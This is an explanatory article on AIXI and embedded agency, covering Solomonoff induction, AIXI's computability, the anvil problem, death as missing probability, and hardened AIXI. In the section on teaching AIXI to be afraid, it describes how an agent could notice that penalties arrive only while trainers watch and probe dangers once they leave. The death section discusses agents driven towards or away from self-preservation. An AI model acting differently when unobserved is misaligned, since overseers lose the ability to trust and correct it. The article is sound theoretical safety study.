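# Embedded agency in AIXI-style models: agents and environments as parts of one computable history

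## What does AIXI assume about the agent and its world?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The agent starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings, considers every computable way they might work, and acts to maximize its expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict a sequence from an unknown source with decision theory, which picks the best action when the probabilities are known. No computer can run AIXI, which Hutter called its major drawback from the start, so researchers use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence defined as the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones.

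AIXI is the standard example of an agent that stands outside its world. Its environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as inputs but does not contain the agent. People, robots and software on a server are usually called "embedded" agents because they are physical parts of the world they act in. Since the early 2010s, several researchers have modified AIXI so that a single program generates both the agent's actions and its perceptions.

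### Actions, percepts and histories

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the alternating sequence of actions and percepts up to a given time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward might come from a human supervisor.

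A policy $\pi$ gives a probability for each action after each history. An environment $\nu$ gives a probability for each percept after each history and action. Together they fix the probability of every history, written $h_t$ for the first $t$ steps:

$$\nu^\pi(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\;\nu(e_k \mid h_{k-1}a_k)$$

Each step contributes one factor from the agent and one from the environment, and both may depend on the entire past. Most work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) assumes that the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. AIXI does not make this assumption.

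### Weighing every program that fits

Leave actions aside for a moment and take prediction alone. Solomonoff's idea, from 1964, was to feed coin flips into a universal computer $U$ that reads its input bit by bit and writes its output symbol by symbol, never erasing anything. (The technical name is a monotone Turing machine.) The probability that the output begins with the string $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

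where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Strictly, each $p$ in the sum ends at the bit that completes $x$, so that no run of coin flips counts twice. A particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 1/1024, and every extra bit halves that. Short programs therefore carry most of the weight, though no program that fits the data ever drops to zero. To predict the next symbol $a$, divide: $M(a \mid x) = M(xa)/M(x)$.

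Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing any more. If a program prints only $x$, its weight counts towards $M(x)$ but not towards any continuation of $x$, so the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than one. This makes $M$ a semimeasure, a function that assigns at most 1 to the empty string and assigns each string at least as much as all its one-symbol extensions combined. These programs can't all be excluded, because no procedure can identify them all. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to interpret the missing probability, either as the chance that the sequence ends or as a defect of the predictor, which leaves part of the future without a forecast.

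No program computes $M$ exactly, but a program can approximate it from below. It runs all programs side by side for longer and longer, and adds $2^{-|p|}$ each time the output of another program $p$ is found to begin with $x$. The estimate never decreases, and it converges to $M(x)$. A function that can be approximated this way is called lower semicomputable. Estimates of the prediction $M(xa)/M(x)$ can both rise and fall, because the estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise. They still converge to the right value, but at no stage can anyone tell how far off they are. Such a function is called limit computable. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the predictions are limit computable, but that no procedure approximates them purely from below or purely from above.

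$M$ can also be described as a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures $\nu$, each weighted in proportion to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$. A weighted sum of everything in a computability class is called a universal mixture, and Solomonoff induction means predicting with this mixture.

In the simplest case, a program $p$ of length $|p|$ prints an infinite sequence, and a predictor that always guesses the symbol $M$ rates most likely makes at most $|p|$ wrong guesses. Each wrong guess means that $M$ assigned the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so the value of $M$ on the true sequence at least halves. That value cannot fall below $2^{-|p|}$, because $p$ always contributes that much to the sum. Leike gives this argument for deterministic sequences in general, and adds that the probability $M$ assigns to the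 right symbol approaches one more slowly than any computable function.

### Letting the actions in

Hutter's move from prediction to action was to give the machine a second source of input. As *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the set-up, the environment reads the agent's actions on an input tape and writes observations and rewards on an output tape. The notation for the resulting probability is $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, where $e_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ percepts. The double bar separates the percepts, to which the environment assigns probabilities, from the actions, which it only reads. Such a $\nu$ is a chronological semimeasure if it meets two conditions. Percepts up to step $t$ may not depend on actions after step $t$. And whatever action comes next, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may not add up to more than the probability of the percepts so far. AIXI's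 universal mixture is

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

over all lower semicomputable environments of this kind, with weights $w_\nu$ that favour simple ones.

The mixture $\xi$ does not assign probabilities to actions. Leike warns that the older name for an environment, "conditional semimeasure", has misled people on this point, since an environment is not a joint distribution over actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that $\xi$ is not even a semimeasure as a function of whole histories. For example, if two actions are available and the percept probabilities sum to one after each, the values $\xi$ assigns to one-step histories sum to two.

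AIXI plans with this mixture. At step $k$, with a last step $m$, it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $o$ and $r$ are observations and rewards and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum collects every program that, given these actions, prints exactly these observations and rewards, and adds up the weights. Since the early part of the string is what has already happened, programs that contradict the past drop out; *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI's learning as this elimination of machines. The square bracket is the reward from now until the end. The sums over percepts then average over what the world may do, and each "max" takes the best action available at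 that point. The agent performs the first action of the plan, receives a percept, and calculates afresh. Other versions let $m$ go to infinity and discount later rewards so that the total stays finite.

### Two levers, with numbers

A simple example has two possible environments instead of infinitely many. The agent can press a left or a right lever, and each press gives a reward of 1 or 0. In environment A, the left lever gives 1 with probability 3/4 and the right lever with probability 1/4. In environment B, these probabilities are swapped. A's program is one bit shorter than B's, so A starts with weight 2/3 and B with 1/3.

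The agent presses left. The mixture assigns probability 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 7/12 to a payout. If the lever pays, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the payout, then divides by the mixture's probability. A's weight becomes (2/3 × 3/4) ÷ 7/12 = 6/7, and B's falls to 1/7. On the next press, the left lever pays with probability 19/28, about 0.68, and the right with probability 9/28. If the first press had paid nothing, A's weight would have dropped to 2/5, and the right lever would be more likely to pay, with probability 11/20.

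The agent evaluates these branches before it acts. With two presses in all, pressing left first gives an expected reward of 7/12 from the first press, plus 7/12 × 19/28 + 5/12 × 11/20 from the best second press in each case, for a total of about 1.21. Pressing right first gives about 1.04. So AIXI, restricted to these two hypotheses, presses left and chooses its second press based on the result.

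In AIXI only percepts are evidence, so the weights stay at 2/3 and 1/3 when the agent presses and change only when the payout arrives. The press cannot favour one environment over the other because neither assigns it any probability.

### When the mixture finds the truth

The condition for successful learning is dominance. A distribution $Q$ dominates another distribution $P$ if there is a constant $c > 0$ such that $Q(x) \ge c\,P(x)$ for every finite string $x$. A mixture dominates each of its components, with the component's weight as the constant, because the other terms in the sum are nonnegative. If the process that generates the history is one of the components, the mixture contains a grain of truth.

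David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central theorem in 1962. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for a true environment $\mu$, a mixture $\xi$ and any policy $\pi$. If $\xi^\pi$ dominates $\mu^\pi$, then with probability one their predictions about the entire future converge, in the sense that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event shrinks to zero. This holds even if the environment changes over time, never repeats itself, or contains irreversible traps. The expected total shortfall of the mixture's forecasts against the true ones, measured in bits, is also at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$. If B is the true environment in the lever example, this limit is about 1.6 bits, however long the game lasts.

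The same policy $\pi$ appears on both sides of the condition, so its factors in $\xi^\pi$ and $\mu^\pi$ cancel in the comparison. The hypotheses must therefore include the environment but need not include the policy. The agent can choose its actions by any method, even one that no hypothesis could reproduce, and AIXI relies on this.

Agreement about the future under the agent's own policy need not extend to other policies. Leike points out that the agent learns the value of its own actions but not of the actions it does not take. If the levers were changed so that A and B agreed about the left one and differed about the right, pressing the left lever would never shift the weights. An agent that began by preferring the left could then press it forever without finding out what reward the right one gives. Leike also shows that some choices of universal computer, and hence of starting weights,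 make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concludes that the intelligence measure on which AIXI scores highest is entirely subjective. AIXI is therefore an "upper bound" only relative to a choice of universal computer.

### A policy that nothing can alter

AIXI assumes that reality consists of two machines, an agent and an environment, that interact only by exchanging messages. The environment computes percepts from actions, and the agent computes actions from percepts. The environment may contain stars, cities and computers, but not the computation that selects the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore call AIXI a Cartesian dualist whose policy cannot be overwritten by anything in the environment.

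The "max" operators in the planning formula express this assumption. They treat the agent as free to choose any action at every later step, by the same rule as before, whatever percepts arrive. A hypothesis can describe a world that stops responding to the agent's actions, since a program may ignore its input, but it cannot describe a world that changes how the agent chooses those actions. This limitation is the source of the anvil problem, the worry that AIXI could not understand that an anvil falling on its hardware would destroy it.

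Leike observes that the dualistic model fits a program that plays chess, Go or a video game, and takes this to explain why the model is so common in AI research. A chess opponent's moves, for example, cannot change the program's code. Leike considers a physicalistic model more appropriate for an agent whose computation takes place in the same physical world as everything else, but in 2016 judged the theory of decisions in such models to be underdeveloped.

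### Alexei and Emmy

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known statement of the problems a replacement would have to deal with, first in a series of posts beginning with *Embedded Agents* (2018) and then in a paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019). They compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence and is, in their phrase, "the universe poking itself". Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of it. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he chooses by comparing the outputs for different inputs. Emmy has no such function. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the environment, and since she takes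 only one action, it is unclear what comparing it with the others would mean.

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a model of Alexei, their example of an agent that is not embedded in its world. Unlike AIXI, embedded agents such as Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these differences as separate problems. For instance, an agent can modify itself because it is made of parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, making it unclear which outputs are the agent's own. An agent too small to store even one accurate model of its world also cannot do Bayesian updating in the usual way.

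The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent can choose badly when its model of the world includes itself. The agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is money. It has its own source code and that of the universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take five I get $x$, and if I take ten I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is larger than $y$, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten.

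If the agent found a proof of the sentence "if I take five I get five, and if I take ten I get nothing", it would take the five. That would make the sentence true, including the second half, because a conditional with a false premise counts as true in logic. The agent can carry out this reasoning in its own logic, so it can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any sentence for which this can be proved is itself provable. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes five dollars.

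A probabilistic agent has a milder version of this problem. If it is certain that it will not take the ten, its expected payoff conditional on taking the ten is undefined, because the calculation divides zero by zero. AIXI avoids both problems because it treats its actions as inputs, so it doesn't assign them probabilities or prove anything about them.

### Harder to compute than its own hypotheses

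Demski and Garrabrant also remark that AIXI is made of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than the environments it considers. Computability theory makes this precise. It ranks problems by how powerful an oracle a computer would need to solve them, where an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. The most basic is a halting oracle, which answers whether a given program ever stops. Limit computable functions are the highest level that an ordinary computer can still approach by running longer and longer.

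*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) determines AIXI's level of computability. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is lower semicomputable, and so is the mixture $\xi$. The policy is at a higher level because planning needs the probability of future percepts given past ones. This probability is a ratio and, as with Solomonoff's predictions, is only limit computable. The agent must then pick the best action, and two actions may have exactly the same value. Either would do, but establishing that two endlessly fluctuating estimates have the same limit can require going up another level.

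The original definition for an infinite horizon adds another complication because it counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a tiny reward and the world continues forever with no further rewards. The original definition ranks the second action higher. Leike and Hutter's alternative counts every reward the agent receives, which brings the difficulty back down.

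| Object | Level of computability |
|---|---|
| An environment in AIXI's class | lower semicomputable |
| The universal mixture $\xi$ | lower semicomputable |
| AIXI within a fixed margin of the best value, every reward counted | limit computable |
| AIXI exactly, every reward counted | at most limit computable with a halting oracle |
| AIXI within a fixed margin, only endless futures counted | above limit computable for some universal computers |

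*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* called AIXI "only limit-computable". The 2015 results support that description for the version that tolerates a small margin of error and counts every reward. For the exact agent, the table gives only an upper bound on how uncomputable it is.

AIXI is not computable on any universal computer, as a proof by contradiction shows. Suppose some program computed AIXI's policy. An environment could then run this program alongside the agent, giving reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do and reward 1 forever after the first departure. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI receives no reward in it and eventually learns to expect none, so its estimate of the best achievable value falls below $w$. But the environment has predicted every percept with certainty, so its weight has never dropped.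 The mixture must therefore value a departure at $w$ or more, which contradicts the lower estimate. In general, no environment among the hypotheses of such an agent can compute the agent's policy, because that environment could be modified to simulate the agent and reward only departures from the policy.

AIXI's class of possible environments therefore excludes any world in which AIXI actually runs. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an environment containing another AIXI falls outside the class, so the grain of truth is missing and the convergence theorem no longer applies. Reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs able to consult them, are one way to solve this problem. The mismatch doesn't affect a single AIXI in a computable environment, because its policy cancels out of the comparison on which learning depends. If a hypothesis must also generate the actions,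 the policy no longer cancels, and no hypothesis in the class can match the process that produces the actions, which make up half of the history.

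## What goes wrong when AIXI runs inside the world it models?

If AIXI were built into a robot, its choices would depend on a processor that can overheat or break, but AIXI would plan as if they did not. This problem arises whether the robot has imaginary hardware of unlimited power or runs an approximation of AIXI. Critics usually discuss Hutter's own approximation, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to $l$ bits long and gives each of them at most $t$ computing steps per action. AIXItl is computable but too slow to use. It takes roughly $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per action, which is more than $10^{300}$ for programs of up to 1,000 bits.

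### The anvil problem

The usual form of this complaint comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Anvil Problem*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, quotes his prediction that AIXI and AIXItl would eventually drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". In his view, neither can represent an outside event that changes how it computes. A hypothesis can predict that the camera will go dark, but the planning formula still has AIXI choosing the best action at every step after the anvil lands.

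*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the argument as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes sweeping a scanner over the robot's transistors and feeding the readings to AIXI, so that it can learn how its body works. Bensinger answers that AIXI would get good at predicting the scanner but would still assume that its future actions result from correct updating on intact memories. That assumption is part of AIXI's definition, so no observation can revise it. AIXI's predictions about what it would see after a blow smashed its camera would depend on its past. It might expect to go on seeing the lab or, if it had noticed grit on the lens, to see better.

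An AIXI specialist, commenting anonymously on an earlier post of Bensinger's, replied that to an agent that cares only about reward, the end of its computation is no different from an endless run of black images and the lowest reward. A computable environment can produce such a run by behaving normally until the anvil lands, then ignoring every action and printing zeros. AIXI therefore has hypotheses on which dropping the anvil is a disaster. Whether it avoids dropping the anvil depends on how much weight those hypotheses have beforehand.

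Bensinger expects AIXI to give very little weight to programs that reproduce the robot's past and then switch to something unprecedented. Describing the switch takes extra bits, so a shorter program will reproduce the same past and carry on as usual. Xia objects that a sequence like 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 leads naturally to 2 and then to endless zeros. Bensinger replies that a robot's experiences on the way to a cliff edge don't resemble a countdown, and that every earlier run of bad or blank percepts ended.

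This argument assumes that the switch is a separate piece of code. If the best hypothesis computes the physics of the whole room, including the robot's camera and wiring, the physics already implies that the signal stops when the anvil lands, and a hypothesis in which the pictures continue would need the extra bits. A commenter called Cyan made this objection, asking why a false picture of the world should be simpler than one in which the agent has a body. In the same discussion, Bensinger granted that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start without a conception of death and eventually arrive at one.

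Another commenter imagined an AIXI spread over several machines in different places that share their data. It could lose one machine and find that it no longer saw or moved anything there. After a few such losses, it would infer by ordinary induction what losing the last machine would mean. A learner with a single body, such as a robot, never gets this evidence.

### Teaching AIXI to be afraid

According to *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter suggests having a human watch the agent and control its rewards. If AIXI lifts the anvil or wanders towards a volcano, the human lowers the reward a little, and raises it again as AIXI backs away. AIXI then learns to avoid the danger without having to understand it.

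Bensinger finds several weaknesses in this plan. Some dangers give no warning, and penalizing a robot for going near cliffs works poorly if it has to rescue climbers from them. AIXI also learns only what its trainers consider deadly, so if it predicts that they will overlook some exotic threat, it expects no penalty and has no reason to be careful. Small penalties may not deter AIXI if it suspects that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. A penalty large enough to deter it would have to rival all the reward it could ever obtain, and avoiding that penalty might then dominate everything it does. Finally, AIXI can notice that penalties come only when a hand is near the button. Once the trainers leave, it may test whether approaching the cliff edge still brings a penalty and find that it doesn't.

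Most of these difficulties also arise with children. The commenter Cyan remarked that, without close supervision, their own children would long ago have been maimed or killed by this kind of mistake. Bensinger accepted the comparison but argued that a person who watches others die, suffer brain damage or take drugs can draw conclusions about a class of beings that includes the observer. AIXI cannot place itself in such a class, because no computable program exactly models AIXI.

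### Death as missing probability

The mathematics of AIXI already contains something that looks like death. Its hypotheses are semimeasures, so the probabilities they give to the next percept may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed to read the shortfall

$$L_\nu(h_{t-1}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{t-1}a_t)$$

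as the probability, according to environment $\nu$, that the agent dies at step $t$. Dying here means that no percept arrives. Since a policy chooses actions only after histories that end in a percept, the agent can never act again.

Martin and colleagues then proved that this kind of death is equivalent to a more familiar one. Take any environment with a shortfall and add a special "death percept" that carries a reward of 0. Give it exactly the missing probability, and let it repeat forever once it has appeared. The new environment's probabilities add up to one, and every policy has the same value in it as before, because the added futures contribute only zeros. An agent that maximizes reward therefore behaves as if death were worth 0, although nobody wrote that number into its goals. (This holds for the version of AIXI that counts every reward received.)

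Death has value 0, and whether that is a good or bad outcome depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues first considered an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has positive value, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, but here the value of death stays at 0.

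*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of this. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step $t$ count with weight $2^{-t}$. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes these values to −2 and −1/3, so the agent chooses action 2. Always choosing action 2 would be worth −1 if it carried no risk, so the chance of dying now raises the policy's value.

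Martin and colleagues suggested that this might serve as a tripwire. An agent built with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, ideally before it could threaten anyone. They conceded that a suicidal agent is also a hazard, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

AIXI does not know its true environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death, and it tends to underestimate that risk the longer it survives. For example, one possible world might kill the agent with probability 1/10 at every step, while a safe copy of that world is identical except that the agent never dies. Each time the agent survives, its percept was more probable under the safe copy, so the dangerous world loses weight relative to the copy. After twenty steps, that relative weight has fallen to about an eighth of its initial value. Only the agent's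 death would be evidence for the dangerous world over the copy, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues proved that, in any computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to zero, however high the true risk.

The result does not extend to paths the agent avoids. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so its observations never distinguish the deadly world from its safe copy. AIXI can go on believing that the jump would kill it, because it would lose that belief only by taking risks and surviving them.

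These theorems refute the claim that AIXI cannot represent death, but they do not settle whether it would expect to die under an anvil. That depends on whether the hypotheses that fit its past tend to stop producing percepts when something smashes its hardware. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote nine years later, reports no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. If the missing probability is instead a gap in the forecast, every way of distributing it over possible futures is equally admissible.

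### The Heating Up game

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which the agent's computing can itself affect its reward. A box contains ten prizes and is meant to release one to each agent. The agent can take its one prize, for a reward of 1, or try to crack the box open and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, a function designed to be very hard to undo. The box has a thermometer, and if the agent's computing gives off too much heat, the box destroys its contents and the agent gets nothing, whatever action it takes.

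In AIXI's framework, two agents that send the same actions must face the same probabilities of reward, even if one runs hot and the other stays cool. Soares concluded that no agent and environment in this framework can represent the game, and that the intelligence measure on which AIXI scores highest does not test for it.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers the example weak. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, those choices are among its actions, and it will learn that some of them are followed by heat and ruined prizes. If it has no such control, the game is unfair to it, though with experience it could still predict that it will heat up. The outcome depends on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its environment. Soares answered a similar point in an earlier online discussion of his paper. He agreed that an agent with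 a heat channel might win but doubted that AIXItl could, because it runs all its programs at every step and cannot pause.

Wyeth's reply addresses the objection that such an agent could never learn about the heat it produces. It does not resolve Soares's other objection, that there is no general definition of doing well for an agent whose computation is itself an event in the world.

### The robot in the radioactive room

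Wyeth's improved version of the game lets the heat disrupt the hardware, so that the agent does things it never decided to do. In a simpler case, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would not learn to stay out of those rooms, because it plans its actions and never predicts them. It would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

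Suppose that staying in the corridor gives a reward of 1/2. In the room, the correct movement gives 1 and any other movement gives 0, but four times out of five the radiation replaces the correct movement with a wrong one. The robot's history records the movements its body made. From that history AIXI correctly learns that the correct movement gives 1, so it plans to make that movement and expects a reward of 1 in the room, but its average reward there is 1/5. Wyeth compares AIXI's view of its past mistakes to that of someone who takes over the controller after watching a clumsy friend play a video game, since the friend's blunders aren't evidence about the rules of the game.

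Wyeth and Hutter had first argued about whether AIXI would drop the anvil. Hutter maintained that it would not, since people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. They eventually noticed that they had different ideas of what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. The usual definition does not specify this, because AIXI never produces such a history when it follows its own policy.

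The version they arrived at, which Wyeth first called "off-policy" AIXI and now calls hardened AIXI, ignores the recorded actions. At every step, it works out afresh what it would have done at each earlier step:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent plans from the history of these intended actions and the percepts it actually received. In the example, the history now shows that the robot chose the correct movement in the room but got a reward only one time in five, so hardened AIXI values the room at about 1/5 and stays in the corridor.

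Wyeth backed this up with a theorem. Let $\mu$ be the environment and let $f$ be a corruption rule, which gives the probability of each executed action given the action the agent chose. Define $\mu_f$ as the environment that applies $f$ to the chosen action and responds as $\mu$ would to the executed action. Hardened AIXI with its actions corrupted by $f$ in $\mu$ then receives every sequence of percepts with the same probability as uncorrupted AIXI in $\mu_f$. If both $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is among AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI can learn about the corruption as it would learn about any other feature of its environment.

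This suggests an answer to the anvil problem. Before giving the robot powerful arms, engineers could tamper with its processor in small, reversible ways. Hardened AIXI would learn that tampering with a certain chip corrupts its outputs, and could infer that crushing the chip would corrupt them permanently. The theorem does not prove this last step, which depends on how AIXI generalizes and on whether the engineers give it suitable experience. The theorem also covers only corrupted outputs. It assumes that the agent always remembers its percepts and computes its intended action correctly, and an anvil would prevent both.

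### A trade that requires self-modification

Soares designed a different kind of test for AIXItl in Botworld, a simulated grid on which robots carry small computers that other robots can inspect. One robot starts with cargo worth \$1, and another, called Omega, has cargo worth \$100. Omega will drop its cargo on the third of five steps if the first robot commits to dropping its own. Omega checks this by inspecting the first eight registers of the first robot's computer, which must contain a short program that drops the cargo and then waits. Soares wrote a minimal fixed program that passes the inspection, picks up the \$100 cargo and carries it home.

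AIXItl cannot do this, however large it is and however often it replays the game. Its output goes to a single register, and the registers that Omega inspects hold AIXItl's own code, which it has no means of changing. Soares concluded that AIXItl, once it is a physical part of the world, is no longer superior to every other agent with the same limits on time and length. (As Wyeth later pointed out, the original guarantee was narrower, since AIXItl outdoes only those programs that provably perform well.)

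Readers disputed what the example shows. Some blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot's body, since no program can perform an action that its body does not offer, just as people cannot rewrite their brains by force of will. One reader proposed running AIXItl's output as a new program for the robot, then restoring AIXItl from a backup. Soares replied that a machine that replaces its own code may no longer be AIXItl after the first step, in which case the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply to it. He did not rule out that someone could train a variant to win, but he said nobody knew whether it would keep the properties that make AIXI worth studying.

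Cyan challenged the broader claim that AIXI cannot learn certain facts about itself. Cyan argued that a program simulating the room, the robot and all its circuits would predict the percepts well and gain weight, so AIXI would learn that the robot exists. During the argument, Cyan realized that the simulation can follow the signals from the camera to the processor's input but not through to its output, because the planning formula supplies the action there, whatever the simulated processor would have done.

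Others pointed out that AIXI has hypotheses in which its actions stop mattering at some point and a successor program takes control of its body. This comes close to describing self-modification, but the successor must be computable, so it can't be AIXI itself. These hypotheses also help AIXI decide whether to modify itself only if they have substantial weight before it has seen any modification happen.

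### Dualism or unlimited computation?

Some of these failures would remain even if the robot had unlimited computing power, so they come from dualism alone. An anvil could still smash the hardware, radiation could still alter its outputs, and Omega would still read registers that the agent cannot write. In each case, the world affects the agent, or responds to it, through something other than percepts and actions. Wyeth calls such routes side-channels and treats them as a separate problem from limited computation. The Heating Up game involves both problems. The thermometer is a side-channel, but the hash is an obstacle only to an agent with limited computing power.

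To show a separate problem caused by limited computation, Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. To compare them all, the predictor must run for more than $t$ steps itself, and so must any world that contains it. It therefore gives zero probability to its own existence. This argument concerns exact simulation. Wyeth notes that an approximation of AIXI can use probabilistic hypotheses and treat whatever is too complex to compute as partly random, so it can still have a rough model of a world that contains it.

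Wyeth no longer expects to learn much about limited computation directly from the theory of AIXI, since an agent with unlimited computing power never needs a calculator or a scratchpad. The version of AIXI built on reflective oracles also has unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main limitation. They say it is unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself. This is also unclear for hardened AIXI, because any real machine would only approximate the actions that hardened AIXI tries to reconstruct. With more computing power, the agent might see its earlier, cruder choices as corrupted actions and conclude that getting still more computing power reduces corruption, but Wyeth has not been able to prove that it would.

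## Can one program generate both the actions and the percepts?

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to write the whole history of actions and percepts as one string, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$, and apply Solomonoff's method to all of it. Each hypothesis then has to account for the actions as well as the percepts, instead of taking the actions as inputs. Wyeth recalls believing, as a new student of Hutter's, that this idea had "brilliantly solved" the problem, and later concluding that it makes a worse theory of intelligence. It leaves open how the agent should plan, and the hypotheses can't generate AIXI's actions because those actions are too hard to compute. Wyeth and Hutter found that other researchers usually assumed the approach would fail but had not proved it.

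### One distribution over whole histories

Meulemans and colleagues call a single hypothesis of this kind a universe. A universe $\lambda$ gives a probability to every history $h_t$, and also to every history that breaks off just after an action. Division then yields two conditional probabilities:

$$\lambda(a_t \mid h_{t-1}) = \frac{\lambda(h_{t-1}a_t)}{\lambda(h_{t-1})}, \qquad \lambda(e_t \mid h_{t-1}a_t) = \frac{\lambda(h_t)}{\lambda(h_{t-1}a_t)}$$

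The first has the form of a policy and the second has the form of an environment. Multiplying them along a history gives back $\lambda(h_t)$, because each denominator cancels the numerator before it. Any universe can therefore be written as a policy interacting with an environment, as in AIXI's framework.

A program's output can be split into an action part (the policy) and a percept part (the environment) even if the program computes both together. For example, a program might simulate a planet with a robot on it and update the robot's processor and the rain with the same line of code. The split is still possible because it depends on the probabilities of actions and percepts, not on the program's structure. It is unique if the universe gives every history a positive probability. Otherwise, the policy and the environment are undefined after histories with probability zero.

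A universe in this sense is only a distribution over one agent's actions and percepts, with no separate entry for the agent's hardware. The program can include other agents, but they matter only through their effect on this agent's history. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, a universe can include a rule about the agent's actions, such as that the robot's movements come out wrong four times out of five in the radioactive room.

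### From policies and environments to histories, and back

Wyeth and Hutter define two maps between these descriptions. The map "dual" takes an environment $\nu$ and a policy $\pi$ and returns the history distribution $\nu^\pi$. The map "env" takes a history distribution and keeps only the percept factors:

$$\text{env}(\lambda)(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \lambda(e_k \mid h_{k-1}a_k)$$

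They illustrate their results with what they call the simplest possible environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to that output. If a policy outputs 1 with probability 3/4, combining it with this environment gives the one-step history "1, 1" probability 3/4, "0, 0" probability 1/4, and the two mismatched histories probability 0. Dividing each history's probability by the probability of its action recovers the environment. The result is 1 for both matching histories and 0 for the others, so the policy's probabilities cancel out and the percept always copies the action.

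If the policy always outputs 1, the history "1, 1" has probability 1, and calculating the probability of a percept given action 0 requires dividing zero by zero. The history distribution then contains no information about what would have followed a 0, although the environment used to construct it did.

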